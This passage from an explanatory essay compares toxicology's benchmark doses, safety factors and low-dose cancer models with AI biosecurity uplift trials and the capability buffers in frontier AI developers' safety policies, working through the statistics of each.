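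Hong and colleagues also looked for a dose-response relation among the people who had AI, whose use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. Heavier users were not significantly more successful at growing cells, which Hong and colleagues take as evidence against a simple relation between dose and outcome. This evidence is weak because the estimated odds ratio is 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, which is compatible with a substantial benefit. The amount of use was also not assigned at random, so people who were struggling may have asked for more help.

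One common explanation for why the models did not help more is that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people acquire by doing something rather than reading about it. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that bad advice was also to blame. In the original analysis of one task, 56 people with AI appeared to have completed the planning stage correctly, but only 12 of them succeeded at the hands-on stage. The new analysis found that only 29 had started the hands-on stage with a workable plan, so the success rate at that stage was up to 41% rather than 21%. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so the same trial might find more uplift today.

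Earlier laboratory studies were even smaller, with ten participants or fewer by Hong and colleagues' count. One of them, a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory called *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), also compared AI with internet access alone. With five people in each group and nobody succeeding without AI, four of the five with AI would have to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant.

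### Larger effects at the computer

Trials of work done entirely on computers have found much more uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI. The researchers randomly assigned another 47, who had scientific training and programming experience, to work either only with AI or only without it. Overall, accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it.

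The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, but Zhang and colleagues describe the result as 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, repeats the phrase. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a 5% success rate means odds of 0.053. Multiplying these odds by 4.16 gives odds of 0.22, which is a success rate of 18%, or about 3.6 times as high as 5%. The gap between an odds ratio and a ratio of success rates is small when success is rare and grows as success becomes more common.

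The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also gives an odds ratio. Non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a virology experiment as those who used only the internet. The table converts these results, assuming a fixed rate of success without AI.

| Trial | Published estimate (95% interval) | As a ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|
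| Hong and colleagues, core laboratory tasks | Ratio of success rates: 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Hong and colleagues, typical laboratory task | Ratio of success rates: 1.42 (0.74–2.62) | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues, computer-based problems | Odds ratio: 4.16 (2.63–6.87) | 3.6 (2.4–5.3) if 5% succeed without AI |
| AISI, written plans | Odds ratio: 4.7 (2.8–7.9) | 4.0 if 5% succeed without AI, 1.6 if 50% do |

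According to the review, the difference between the first two trials suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work. This is probably right, since both trials used models of the same generation. But the participants and tasks also differed, and when both results are expressed as ratios of success rates, the interval for the computer-based problems slightly overlaps the interval for a typical laboratory task.

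Results also vary a great deal within one trial. On a virology test, novices in Zhang and colleagues' trial scored 0.277 with AI and 0.051 without it, a ratio of 5.4. On a long design problem, they scored 0.534 with AI and 0.582 without it. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that problem, which probably removed much of what AI could have added.

Vaccaro and colleagues list nine earlier public evaluations, which are hard to combine because four have no published sample size and only one, by OpenAI, has public data. That trial had 100 participants and an uplift ratio U of 1.15, which was not significant. Anthropic's trials suggest that such figures can be unstable. In one, where people drafted plans to acquire a biological weapon, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a U of 2.1, which was significant. In a later trial of the same kind, the same model's U was 1.5 and not significant.

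Organisations use the word "uplift" in different ways. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), some use it for any improvement in human performance and others only for help with harmful tasks, while OpenAI has used it for the difference between one model version and the next.

### Deciding in advance what would matter

To calculate a benchmark dose, assessors must first say how large an effect concerns them. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that uplift researchers likewise choose the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, for example a U of 5, and recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. The number needed depends strongly on the share of people who succeed without AI. These figures come from the usual approximation for comparing two proportions, with a two-sided 5% significance level.

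| Success rate without AI | Uplift to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | U = 5 | about 55 |
| 6.6% | U = 2 | about 530 |
| 1% | U = 5 | about 470 |
| 1% | U = 2 | about 3,800 |

A trial the size of Hong and colleagues' is large enough only for the first row, and it is far too small for the others. Very few novices presumably succeed unaided at the tasks that matter most for catastrophic harm, so the last two rows are more realistic.

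If a trial finds no significant difference, Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to follow it with an *equivalence test*. An ordinary test assumes that AI makes no difference and looks for evidence against that. An equivalence test assumes that the difference is large enough to matter, and researchers can call the model safe in this respect only if the data rule that out. They check whether the confidence interval lies entirely inside limits set beforehand. The interval from 0.24 to 2.62 passes if the limits are a fivefold change in either direction, but fails if they are a twofold change. Whether the trial supports a claim of safety therefore depends on the limits, and researchers have to justify the ones they choose.

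Researchers also have to choose a significance level, which depends on which error they consider worse. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous model does more harm than a false alarm, so they keep the 5% level and want only lenient corrections when researchers test many outcomes at once. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a level of 0.5% for new causal claims, to guard against false findings. At that level, the second row of the table would require about 800 people per group instead of 530. A strict level makes sense for claiming that AI causes an effect, but it is dangerous for clearing a model for release, because it makes "no significant uplift" easier to obtain. Both papers recommend reporting effect sizes with confidence intervals, which readers can use to apply either standard.

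The ratio U makes this harder at both ends of the scale. Suppose nobody in a control group of 20 succeeds and one person out of 20 with AI does. U is then infinite, which counts as a red flag in Vaccaro and colleagues' scheme. But if AI made no difference, the one success would be equally likely to occur in either group. No successes among 20 people is also compatible with a true rate as high as 14%, just as no sick rats among 50 is compatible with a rate as high as 6%. Researchers could avoid false flags by reporting the difference in success rates with its interval, and by treating an infinite U as a reason to recruit more people.

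A high baseline limits how large U can be. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg (2025) noted that Anthropic had set one threshold at five times the score of people using the internet. Those people scored 25%, so participants would have had to score 125% to reach the threshold. That is possible only if the scale goes above 100%, and Anthropic did not publish the scale's range.

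In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard that would expose such problems. It covers AI benchmarks, but its main requirements also suit human trials. Developers should state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, say whether they registered those conditions in advance, and give a measure of uncertainty.

### Predicting uplift from AI benchmark scores

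The regression that Vaccaro and colleagues propose as a substitute for repeated human trials would predict U as a weighted sum of a model's AI benchmark scores:

U ≈ β₁ × score₁ + β₂ × score₂ + … + βₙ × scoreₙ.

Researchers would estimate the weights β from past trials and would run a new trial only as a spot check or when the predicted uplift crossed a threshold.

Toxicologists attempt something similar when they expose cells in a dish to a chemical and try to predict its effect on an animal or a person. Cell tests are cheap, and researchers can run them at many more doses than an animal study allows, which makes it easier to fit a curve. But the curve describes only the cells' response, and in a living body the liver may break the chemical down or turn it into something more toxic. An AI benchmark may similarly fail to predict human uplift, because a user may ask the wrong question, fail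 to notice a wrong answer, or lack the manual skill to act on a right one.

Zhang and colleagues saw this loss directly. On one test of molecular biology, the best model working alone scored 0.492, but novices who had access to AI scored only 0.253. For comparison with the AI working alone, Vaccaro and colleagues define a second ratio,

S = (performance of people with AI) ÷ (the better of people alone and AI alone),

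which is about 0.5 here. People were getting half of what was available, so uplift could rise as they learn to use AI better, even if the model never changed. A regression on the model's scores would miss that entirely.

Ho and Berg reviewed how eight leading developers tested for biological risk as of June 2025. Four had published no such tests. Among the others, AI benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and models had quickly reached or passed expert level on most of these benchmarks. Ho and Berg consider a low score good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score ambiguous, because the questions leave out much of the real work. Saturated scores would also be useless in a regression, because they cannot account for differences in uplift between new models.

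To validate a cell test, toxicologists need a set of chemicals whose effects in animals or people they already know. They fit their prediction rule to some of these chemicals and check it on the rest. The equivalent for AI would be a set of weak and strong models that researchers had tested in human trials with the same tasks, similar participants and the same resources for the control group. Researchers would fit the regression's weights to the results for older models, then predict the uplift from newer models before testing them in trials. Predicting the results for newer models is harder, but it is the relevant test because developers would use the regression on models more capable than any in the data.

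Nothing close to this is public. The longest series in Vaccaro and colleagues' list comes from Anthropic's trials of a virus-reconstruction task, which gave a U of 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. A regression with two AI benchmarks and a constant can fit any three such results perfectly, so a perfect fit would not be evidence that it works. If the uncertainty intervals around these U values are as wide as those of the laboratory trial, even the order of the three models is in doubt.

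The regression would also predict performance only on the harmless stand-in task. To check that a stand-in is good enough, Vaccaro and colleagues propose scoring pairs of tasks for similarity and testing whether uplift on one predicts uplift on the other. Their standard for success is low and inconsistent. In the main text, they suggest that the stand-in should explain more than 25% of the variation in the other task, but in the appendix they accept a correlation of 0.25, which would explain only about 6%. In their worked example, two tasks with a similarity of 0.78 have an 88% chance of meeting the standard. However, Vaccaro and colleagues assumed the coefficients behind this figure, and the same coefficients would give two tasks with no similarity a 68% chance. Researchers would need to replace these coefficients with values measured on pairs of safe tasks, and would still have to assume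 that the pattern extends to dangerous ones.

Testing several models in a single trial would produce a curve more directly. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a piece of machine-learning code run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The task was unrelated to weapons, and the pilot had no group working without AI to serve as the zero dose.

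With more models and a control group, researchers could calculate something like a benchmark dose. Suppose 5% of people complete a stand-in task without AI, and 6%, 9%, 16% and 30% complete it with models that score 130, 140, 150 and 160 on a capability index. Ten per cent extra risk would then be a success rate of 5% + 0.1 × 95% = 14.5%. A straight line between the second and third models reaches this rate at a score of about 148. If the lower confidence bound on that score were 141, a developer could require stronger safeguards for any model that scores above 141 and show how it derived the threshold. The developer still could not divide 141 by 10 to add a safety margin, because the index has no true zero.

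## Safety factors and what could justify them for AI

Once toxicologists have a point of departure, they divide it by *safety factors* to get the *reference dose*, the daily dose that they expect to be safe:

reference dose = point of departure ÷ (factor 1 × factor 2 × …).

The usual factors are 10 for the difference between animals and humans and another 10 for differences among people. The invented chemical's point of departure was 20 milligrams per kilogram per day, so its reference dose is 20 ÷ (10 × 10), or 0.2.

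### Where the hundred came from

In 1954, Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, toxicologists at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposed dividing by 100. In *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*, Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2013) call the number arbitrary and show that its justification changed while the number stayed the same. In 1957, an expert committee of two United Nations agencies intended the 100 to cover differences between species, human disease, errors in estimating what people eat, the much larger number of people exposed than animals tested, and the chance that additives strengthen one another's effects. By the early 1980s, toxicologists were explaining it as 10 times 10, and the explanation no longer included mixtures of chemicals.

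In 1993, the toxicologist Andrew Renwick split each factor of 10 again, into one part for uptake (how fast the body absorbs, breaks down and excretes the chemical) and one for sensitivity (how strongly the organs react to what reaches them). The World Health Organization's chemical safety programme adopted a modified version in 1994, with 4 × 2.5 for the step from animals to humans and 3.16 × 3.16 for differences among people. Renwick admitted that the limited data would have supported a factor of 10 for animal-to-human uptake alone. The smaller numbers multiply to 100, so the scheme would not require a drastic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants.

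The split lets assessors replace one part with a measurement and keep the rest. If researchers find that people clear the invented chemical from their bodies only 1.5 times more slowly than rats do, the total factor becomes 1.5 × 2.5 × 10 = 37.5, and the reference dose rises from 0.2 to 0.53. If people clear it eight times more slowly, the total factor is 200 and the reference dose falls to 0.1.

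Assessors also write 3 as shorthand for the square root of ten, so two factors of 3 multiply to 10 rather than 9. *Derivation of a no‐significant‐risk‐level for tetrabromobisphenol A*, which concerns a flame retardant, divides 25.6 by 10 × 3 × 3 and treats the product as 100 rather than 90, giving 0.26.

Further factors apply when the study was too short, when even the lowest dose had an effect, or when whole types of study are missing. Agencies have often used a factor of 10 for each of the first two cases. For missing data, *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* reports values from 1 to 100. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2026), published in October 2026, is more sparing. It recommends a factor of 2 when a 90-day study is used in place of a lifetime one. When even the lowest dose had an effect, it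 recommends using the ratio between neighbouring doses in the study as the factor. It sets no default for missing data, leaving that to expert judgement.

These choices can change the result nearly 17-fold. The textbook example in the first section divided 50 milligrams by 10,000 to get 0.005 milligrams. If that study lasted 90 days and each dose was three times the one below it, the divisor under the new guidance would be 10 × 10 × 2 × 3 = 600, and the result would be 0.083 milligrams.

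### What the evidence supports

Safety factors have been called arbitrary, but researchers have since measured many of the ratios that the factors stand for. *The Future of Uncertainty Factors With In Vitro Studies Using Human Cells* defends the factors by arguing that nobody should demand more precision than a subject permits. This is a weaker defence, because it would justify almost any number.

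| Difference to allow for | Usual factor | Some measured ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Animals to humans | 10 | For 61 cancer drugs, above 10 for 37% of drugs in mice, 19% in rats and 3% in dogs |
| Person to person | 10 | Too small for an estimated 162 healthy adults per million |
| 90-day study to lifetime study | 2 to 10 | Average of 2.5 in rats |
| Lowest dose with an effect to no-effect level | 3 to 10, or the dose spacing | Average of 2.6 to 2.8 when doses are at most four times apart |

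The cancer drugs are a rare case where researchers know the toxic doses for both animals and people. For each drug, the ratio compares the dose that killed 10% of the animals with the highest dose that patients could tolerate. These drugs are not typical chemicals, and the patients were very ill. Body size explains much of the average difference, because small animals process most chemicals faster for their weight. A mouse can typically tolerate about seven times as much per kilogram as a person, and a rat about four times as much. Body size therefore accounts for a large part of the factor of 10, which leaves less of it to cover differences specific to the chemical.

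For most chemicals there are no human data, so toxicologists compare two animal species and assume that animals and people differ by about as much. In one set of 184 substances, the no-effect level in mice was typically 4.2 times that in rats, but the ratio was about 74 at the 95th percentile. Some of this spread arises because no-effect levels depend on which doses the experimenters chose. In a comparison of mice and rats for 58 compounds, the 95th percentile of the ratio was 15.5 using no-effect levels and 5.6 using doses read from fitted dose-response curves.

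The same thing happens with study length. Rats eat less per kilogram of body weight as they grow, so a fixed concentration in their feed gives them a smaller dose over time. According to research reviewed by Bennekou and colleagues, this alone accounts for a factor of 1.7 out of the 2.5. They also find that the ratio approaches 1 as studies follow the official guidelines on animal numbers and dose spacing more closely, so part of the apparent difference came from poor experimental design rather than from the chemicals.

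The person-to-person factor works well for healthy adults but much less well for some smaller groups. Martin and colleagues report that, for drugs broken down mainly by one liver enzyme, covering 99% of the people with a slow version of that enzyme would take a factor of 52 for uptake alone, compared with the default of 3.16. Premature babies in their first week also often fall outside that default.

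Estimates of how often the full factor of 100 is too small range from under 5% of chemicals to nearly 40%. Martin and colleagues estimate 15% to 20% for studies in rats. The factor is therefore a reasonable allowance for most chemicals, but not a worst-case one. Bennekou and colleagues keep it, mainly because changing it would need international agreement, but they ask for an international group to re-examine its basis.

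### Multiplying probabilities instead of tens

If each factor of 10 is meant to be cautious, multiplying several of them is more cautious than any one of them. Suppose two factors are independent and lognormal (their logarithms follow a bell curve), each with a median of 3 and a 95th percentile of 10. The median of their product is 9. To find its 95th percentile, take each factor's spread S, the 95th percentile divided by the median, and combine the spreads by

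log S = √((log S₁)² + (log S₂)²).

Each factor has a median of 3 and a 95th percentile of 10, so its spread is 10 ÷ 3. The combined spread of two factors is about 5.5, which puts the 95th percentile of their product at 9 × 5.5, or about 49. The conventional 100 would be the 99th percentile. With four such factors, the 95th percentile is about 900, whereas multiplying the four 95th percentiles gives 10,000. These lower figures assume that the factors are independent. If the two factors always rose and fell together, the 95th percentile of their product would be 100.

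WHO's *Guidance Document on Evaluating and Expressing Uncertainty in Hazard Characterization* (2017) sets out an approach of this kind. The assessor chooses a size of effect and a share of the population, then estimates the dose at which that share of people would show an effect at least that large. Chiu (2020) calls this the target human dose. Because every input is a distribution, the estimate comes with a confidence interval. APROBA-Plus, a tool from the Dutch public health institute (RIVM), plots the uncertainty in this dose against the uncertainty in people's exposure, so that a reader can see how far apart the dose and the exposure are (*APROBA-Plus manual 2.0*, 2025).

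*Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty* uses the dry-cleaning solvent perchloroethylene as an example. The point of departure is 3.6 parts per million in air, uncertain by a factor of 1.89. The most sensitive 1% of people are probably affected at a concentration 9.7 times lower, and that ratio is uncertain by a factor of 4.3. Dividing 3.6 by 9.7 gives a central estimate of 0.37 parts per million. Dividing again by the combined uncertainty factor, about 4.9, gives 0.08. An assessor can then say with 95% confidence that at 0.08 parts per million, no more than one person in a hundred would show the chosen effect. The corresponding concentration for one person in a thousand is 0.02 parts per million.

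A conventional reference dose comes with no such statement. The probabilistic method also shows how poor data affects the result. *Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty* repeats the one-in-a-hundred calculation starting from a concentration that had already caused an effect. This requires two more uncertain conversions, and the result drops from 0.08 to 0.01. The method's weakness is that someone has to choose the distributions, and Martin and colleagues point out that different choices can lead to different conclusions.

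### The margins AI developers have used

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had a numerical margin that looks much like a safety factor. Anthropic measured it in *effective compute*, roughly the computation needed to train a model of a given ability if training methods had never improved. It aimed to make its tests trigger at one-sixth of the level that worried it. It would repeat the tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

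Consider a model that only just avoids triggering the tests. By the next round, its effective compute could be four times as great, which leaves a margin of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5. That remainder has to cover whatever people gain in the meantime from better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. In a later version of the policy, Anthropic informally estimated these gains as equivalent to tripling effective compute each year, or about 1.3 times in three months. Since 4 × 1.3 is 5.3, a buffer of 6 was just about enough. (This check is made here for illustration, and Anthropic did not publish it as the reason for choosing 6.)

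The 2023 policy had another margin in its tests of whether a model could act autonomously. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, because Anthropic expected that anyone with a model that succeeded 10% of the time could easily raise that rate much further. This works like a rough tenfold safety factor for tests that understate what a model can do.

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluation was not mature enough "to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". It replaced the buffer with informal forecasts of how results might improve. The new policy called for full testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of other improvements. At the informal rate, six months would add a factor of about 1.7, so the worst-case increase between tests would be about 6.9-fold, more than the old buffer covered.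 The July 2026 version has no numerical buffer either. Anthropic now recommends that developers make a strong argument that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) planned tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning, with an "adequate safety buffer" of unstated size. By the same arithmetic, the buffer would have had to be a factor of about 8. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses *alert thresholds*, which are meant to give warning that a model may reach a critical level of capability before the next full assessment. Google may adjust these thresholds or test more often if progress speeds up. It may also update a threshold if a model sets off an alert but turns out to be far from the critical level. That is sensible when the alert was a false alarm,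 but without a published number, outsiders can't tell whether the change corrects an error or makes the test less cautious.

Dropping the number was more honest than keeping one that nobody could defend. Toxicologists faced the same choice in 1954 but kept their number, which gave them a definite claim, and over several decades they collected the data to test it. An informal forecast is much harder to prove wrong, especially if it is unpublished.

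### Why a tenth of a score means nothing

Suppose a developer decides that a model scoring 80% on a biology test would be dangerous, and wants a tenfold margin. The limit would then be 8%. If the questions are multiple choice with four options, even a model that guesses at random would exceed that limit, because it would score 25% on average.

Even with the guesswork removed, the safety margin from dividing a score by ten depends on how hard the test is. Under the item-response theory formula given earlier, going from 80% to 8% is a drop of 3.8 units of ability. On a test where every task is 2 units more difficult, the same dangerous model would score 35%. A tenth of that is 3.5%, a drop of only 2.7 units.

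Engineers also use safety factors, but they avoid the problem because they divide one load by another. The encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* defines the usual factor as the greatest load that does not cause failure, divided by the load applied. For AI, a few quantities would allow a similar division.

- Effective compute has a true zero, so six times less of it has a definite meaning. But it measures what went into a model, and nobody has shown that a sixfold difference always makes the same difference to danger.
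- The number of attempted attacks and the damage from each success are ordinary quantities that anyone can multiply.
- Probabilities can take a factor while they are small. Tripling a 2% chance of success gives 6%, but tripling 60% gives 180%. Multiplying the odds avoids this, and turns 60% into 82%.
- The yearly probability of a catastrophe can take one too. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, from a think tank on AI policy, tentatively suggests that companies set one threshold two orders of magnitude below the next on such a scale. If the higher threshold were 1 in 10,000 a year, the lower would be 1 in a million. This is a true factor of 100, but the company must first turn its test results into a probability.

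Even if a capability index has no true zero, a developer can still subtract a safety margin from a threshold, because the size of the margin doesn't depend on where the zero lies. For example, if better testing had raised the scores of earlier models by up to 6 points, the illustrative threshold of 141 from the previous section would become 135. The developer would need evidence to support the 6-point figure.

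### What the factors would have to cover

A developer would need to allow for at least four differences between a test and the harm it is a proxy for. The following scheme is invented for illustration.

*Weak elicitation.* Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and fine-tuning. Google notes that others may put much more effort into elicitation than its own testers do. The few published figures, such as Kirgis and colleagues' figures for faulty tasks and token use, are too scattered to yield a general safety factor. To set one, researchers would need two scores for each of many models: the score the developer reported before release and the best score anyone else obtained from the same model with the tools of the time.

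It takes 59 independent ratios to be 95% confident that the largest of them is at least as large as the true 95th percentile, and models from one family are hardly independent. The European data on study length also suggest that a single factor would be wrong. If careful testing shrinks the gap, developers who test carefully should get a smaller factor, which would give developers a reason to test carefully.

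*Improvement after release.* The only general figure in these policies is Anthropic's informal estimate of a threefold gain per year. Anthropic said in 2024 that it had no metric for such gains, so it counted months instead. Researchers could measure them by retesting the same models on a fixed set of tasks every six months with the newest tools. For models that people can download, the factor should cover the whole period in which anyone might still use them. At threefold a year, three years of use would give a factor of 27. Bennekou and colleagues similarly warn against using toxicology's ordinary factors for study length when a chemical accumulates in the body.

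*Differences between attackers.* Toxicologists worry about the people a chemical harms most easily. For AI, the concern is the attackers who gain most from it. Suppose that, with AI, 95 of 100 would-be attackers each have a 0.1% chance of success, and the other five, who already have some training, each have a 20% chance. Those five account for about 91% of the expected successes, and a trial that recruited only novices would miss them. Most trials measure average uplift, because each participant works either with AI or without it. To see how uplift varies from person to person, the same participants need to do both. Ten participants in Zhang and colleagues' study did, but ten people are too few to show what the most capable 1% would do. A useful record would include many more people, at several levels of skill, each doing several tasks with and without AI.

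The ratio between a model's success rate in tests and in real conditions could be above or below 1. A simulated network without alert staff makes an attack look too easy, while a time limit may make it look too hard. Zhang and colleagues found a twofold gap between the best model alone and novices using AI, but both results came from tests. Companies already pay security firms to attack their networks, so researchers could measure the ratio for cyberattacks directly by comparing the same model's success rate in simulations and in these authorised attacks. Nobody can ethically measure it for biological weapons, so researchers would have to rely on pairs of safe tasks, much as toxicologists rely on mice and rats.

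AI developers may already have part of a record that could help justify a safety factor, namely their past forecasts of model capabilities. In 2023, Anthropic promised to forecast its models' capabilities before each training run, and its 2024 policy required forecasts of how test results would change by the next round. *Statistics of past errors as source of safety factors for current models* compares old estimates with later results for physical measurements, uranium in soil, population and energy use, and uses the record of overconfidence to widen the error bars on new estimates. It describes large errors with an exponential distribution instead of a bell curve. On a bell curve, fewer than 3 errors in 1,000 exceed three standard deviations, but about 50 in 1,000 would if errors followed an exponential distribution with an average size of one stated standard deviation. If AI developers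 published their forecasts next to the outcomes, anyone could calculate how much to widen the error bars on the next forecast.

### Which record to collect first

Suppose a test suggests that an attacker would succeed once in 1,000 attempts, and researchers have estimated how much each difference between the test and real attacks might multiply this rate. All figures in this example are invented.

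| Difference | Median factor | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | 1.5 | 3 |
| Improvement after release | 1.7 | 3 |
| Attackers who gain more than average | 2 | 6 |
| Real conditions instead of test conditions | 0.5 | 5 |

Multiplying the cautious values gives a combined factor of 3 × 3 × 6 × 5 = 270 and a success rate of 27%. If the four factors are independent and lognormal, their product has a median of about 2.6 and a 95th percentile of about 38, and using the 95th percentile gives a success rate of just under 4%.

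The factor with the widest distribution affects the result most. If researchers learned that the factors for elicitation and for improvement after release exactly equalled their medians, the result's 95th percentile would fall only from 38 to 33. If they instead narrowed the factor for real conditions so that its own 95th percentile was three times its median rather than ten, the result's 95th percentile would fall to 15. The buffers in company policies mostly account for progress between tests. If real conditions are as poorly understood as these figures assume, a few dozen comparisons between simulated and authorised real attacks would do more to justify a safety factor than testing models more often.

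## The dispute over low doses of chemicals and radiation

Dividing a point of departure by safety factors assumes that some dose is low enough to be safe. Toxicologists accept this for most kinds of harm, but for cancer, US agencies have usually assumed that no such dose exists. The first section's estimate of up to two extra cancers in a town with a trace of solvent in its water depends on the assumption that added risk is proportional to dose all the way down to zero. This assumption is called the *linear no-threshold model*. Scientists have argued about it for decades, and since 2025 two US agencies have reopened the question, one for formaldehyde and the other for radiation.

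### How many animals it would take

Regulators often worry about risks as small as one extra cancer per million people. To detect such a risk directly, researchers would have to compare a group that received the dose with one that did not. The group size needed for a 95% chance of detecting the difference, using a one-sided test at the 5% level, depends on how common the cancer is without the dose.

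| Share of the control group that gets the cancer | Animals needed in each group to detect one extra case in a million |
|---|---|
| None | about 9 million |
| 1% | about 210 billion |
| 20% | about 3.5 trillion |

When some animals get the cancer anyway, an extra risk ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many animals to detect.

The same arithmetic applies to studies of people. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers (all cancers except those of the blood). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the few deaths that low doses of radiation might add as a signal hidden in this noise. Radiation dose is usually measured in millisieverts, and Americans receive about 3 millisieverts a year from natural sources. If 1,000 millisieverts raises a person's chance of dying of cancer by 5 percentage points, which is close to the usual estimate, and the added risk is proportional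 to dose, researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group to detect the effect of 1,000 millisieverts. They would need about 140,000 per group for 100 millisieverts and 14 million for 10.

In the 1970s, the US National Center for Toxicological Research ran the "megamouse" study to investigate the effects of lower doses. Researchers fed the carcinogen 2-acetylaminofluorene to female mice at seven doses, using about 24,000 mice including controls. They wanted to find the dose that causes tumours in 1% of animals, a risk still ten thousand times as high as one in a million. Liver tumours increased almost in a straight line from the lowest dose upwards, while bladder tumours stayed near the control level at the lower doses and then rose steeply. Neither curve shape can therefore be right for every cancer.

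### Four possible curves

The invented chemical from the earlier sections shows how much estimates of low-dose risk depend on the shape of the dose-response curve. Its true extra risk at a dose of d milligrams per kilogram per day is 1 − e^(−0.0001 × d²), and the lower bound on its benchmark dose, for 10% extra risk, was 20 milligrams per kilogram per day. Suppose people receive 0.01 milligrams per kilogram per day, a thousandth of the lowest dose tested.

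Under the linear no-threshold model, assessors draw a straight line from the lower bound down to zero. The line's slope is 0.1 ÷ 20 = 0.005 per milligram, so the extra risk at 0.01 milligrams is 0.005 × 0.01, or 5 in 100,000.

Under a curved model without a threshold, assessors extend the fitted curve instead of replacing it with a straight line. The risk is then 0.0001 × 0.01², or 1 in 100 million. It never reaches zero, but it falls a hundredfold each time the dose falls tenfold.

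Under the *threshold* model, the risk is exactly zero below some dose. The reference dose of 0.2 milligrams in the previous section is based on this model, and 0.01 milligrams is well below that dose.

In *hormesis*, or low-dose benefit, a small dose prevents some illness that people would otherwise have had, perhaps by stimulating the body's defences, and harm begins only at higher doses. The invented chemical could not show this effect, because untreated animals never fall ill, so there is no illness to prevent.

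| Model | Extra risk at 0.01 mg | Expected extra cases in 100 million people | Dose with an extra risk of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear no-threshold | 5 in 100,000 | 5,000 | 0.0002 mg |
| Curved without a threshold | 1 in 100 million | 1 | 0.1 mg |
| Threshold at 5 mg (assumed) | zero | none | just above 5 mg |
| Hormesis | below zero | fewer than without the chemical | above the range that brings a benefit |

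The doses in the last column for the first two models differ 500-fold, though both models use the same animal data. The experiment can do little to show which model is right. At the lowest tested dose of 10 milligrams, the straight line gives a risk of 5% and the curve gives 1%, a difference too small to detect reliably with a group of 50 rats. At 0.01 milligrams, no experiment with a feasible number of rats could distinguish any of the four models, so the argument has to rest on biology and on studies of people.

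### Why the risk might fall in a straight line

A single track of radiation through a cell can break both strands of its DNA. Halving a small dose roughly halves the number of cells hit, but doesn't reduce the damage from each hit. If a single damaged cell can grow into a cancer, the number of cancers should be proportional to the number of hits. The NRC's staff made this argument in a 2012 paper that the NRC still quotes. They considered a threshold unlikely, because it would require either that repair be completely effective at low doses or that a single track be unable to produce an effect. The same reasoning applies to chemicals that react directly with DNA.

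Crump, Hoel, Langley and Peto gave a more general argument in *Fundamental Carcinogenic Processes and Their Implications for Low Dose Risk Assessment* (1976). People develop cancer without the chemical, from causes such as errors in cell division and other exposures. If the chemical adds to a process that is already under way, the population starts partway up the dose-response curve instead of at zero, and a smooth curve looks straight over a short enough distance. Let F be the curve and d₀ the dose of the chemical that would have the same effect as all the existing causes. For a small added dose d,

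extra risk = F(d₀ + d) − F(d₀) ≈ (slope of F at d₀) × d.

A background rate of illness that researchers could easily overlook can determine the risk at low doses. Suppose the existing causes of the illness are equivalent to 1 milligram of the invented chemical. About 1 untreated animal in 10,000 would then fall ill, so a control group of 50 would almost certainly show nothing. The expected illness rates at the three tested doses would hardly change, from 1%, 8.6% and 63% to 1.2%, 9.2% and 64%. But the extra risk at 0.01 milligrams would be 2 in a million instead of 1 in 100 million, or 200 times as high. If the background rate were 1%, that extra risk would be 2 in 100,000.

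The argument holds only if the chemical acts through the same process as the existing causes. If it causes tumours through a separate process, the curve can stay flat at low doses. Even where the argument holds, it supports a straight line, but not necessarily the one regulators draw. In the first version of the example, the true risk is 2 in a million, 25 times lower than the regulators' estimate of 5 in 100,000.

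Variation between people is a further reason to doubt that a population has a threshold. Suppose everyone has a personal threshold for a chemical, and these thresholds follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 10 milligrams and 5% of people below 1 milligram. About 4 people in 10 million would then have thresholds below 0.01 milligrams. The population has no threshold, even though each person does. However, variation alone doesn't make the dose-response curve a straight line. Lowering the dose from 0.01 to 0.001 milligrams would reduce the share of people affected by a factor of more than ten thousand, while a straight line through zero would reduce it by a factor of ten.

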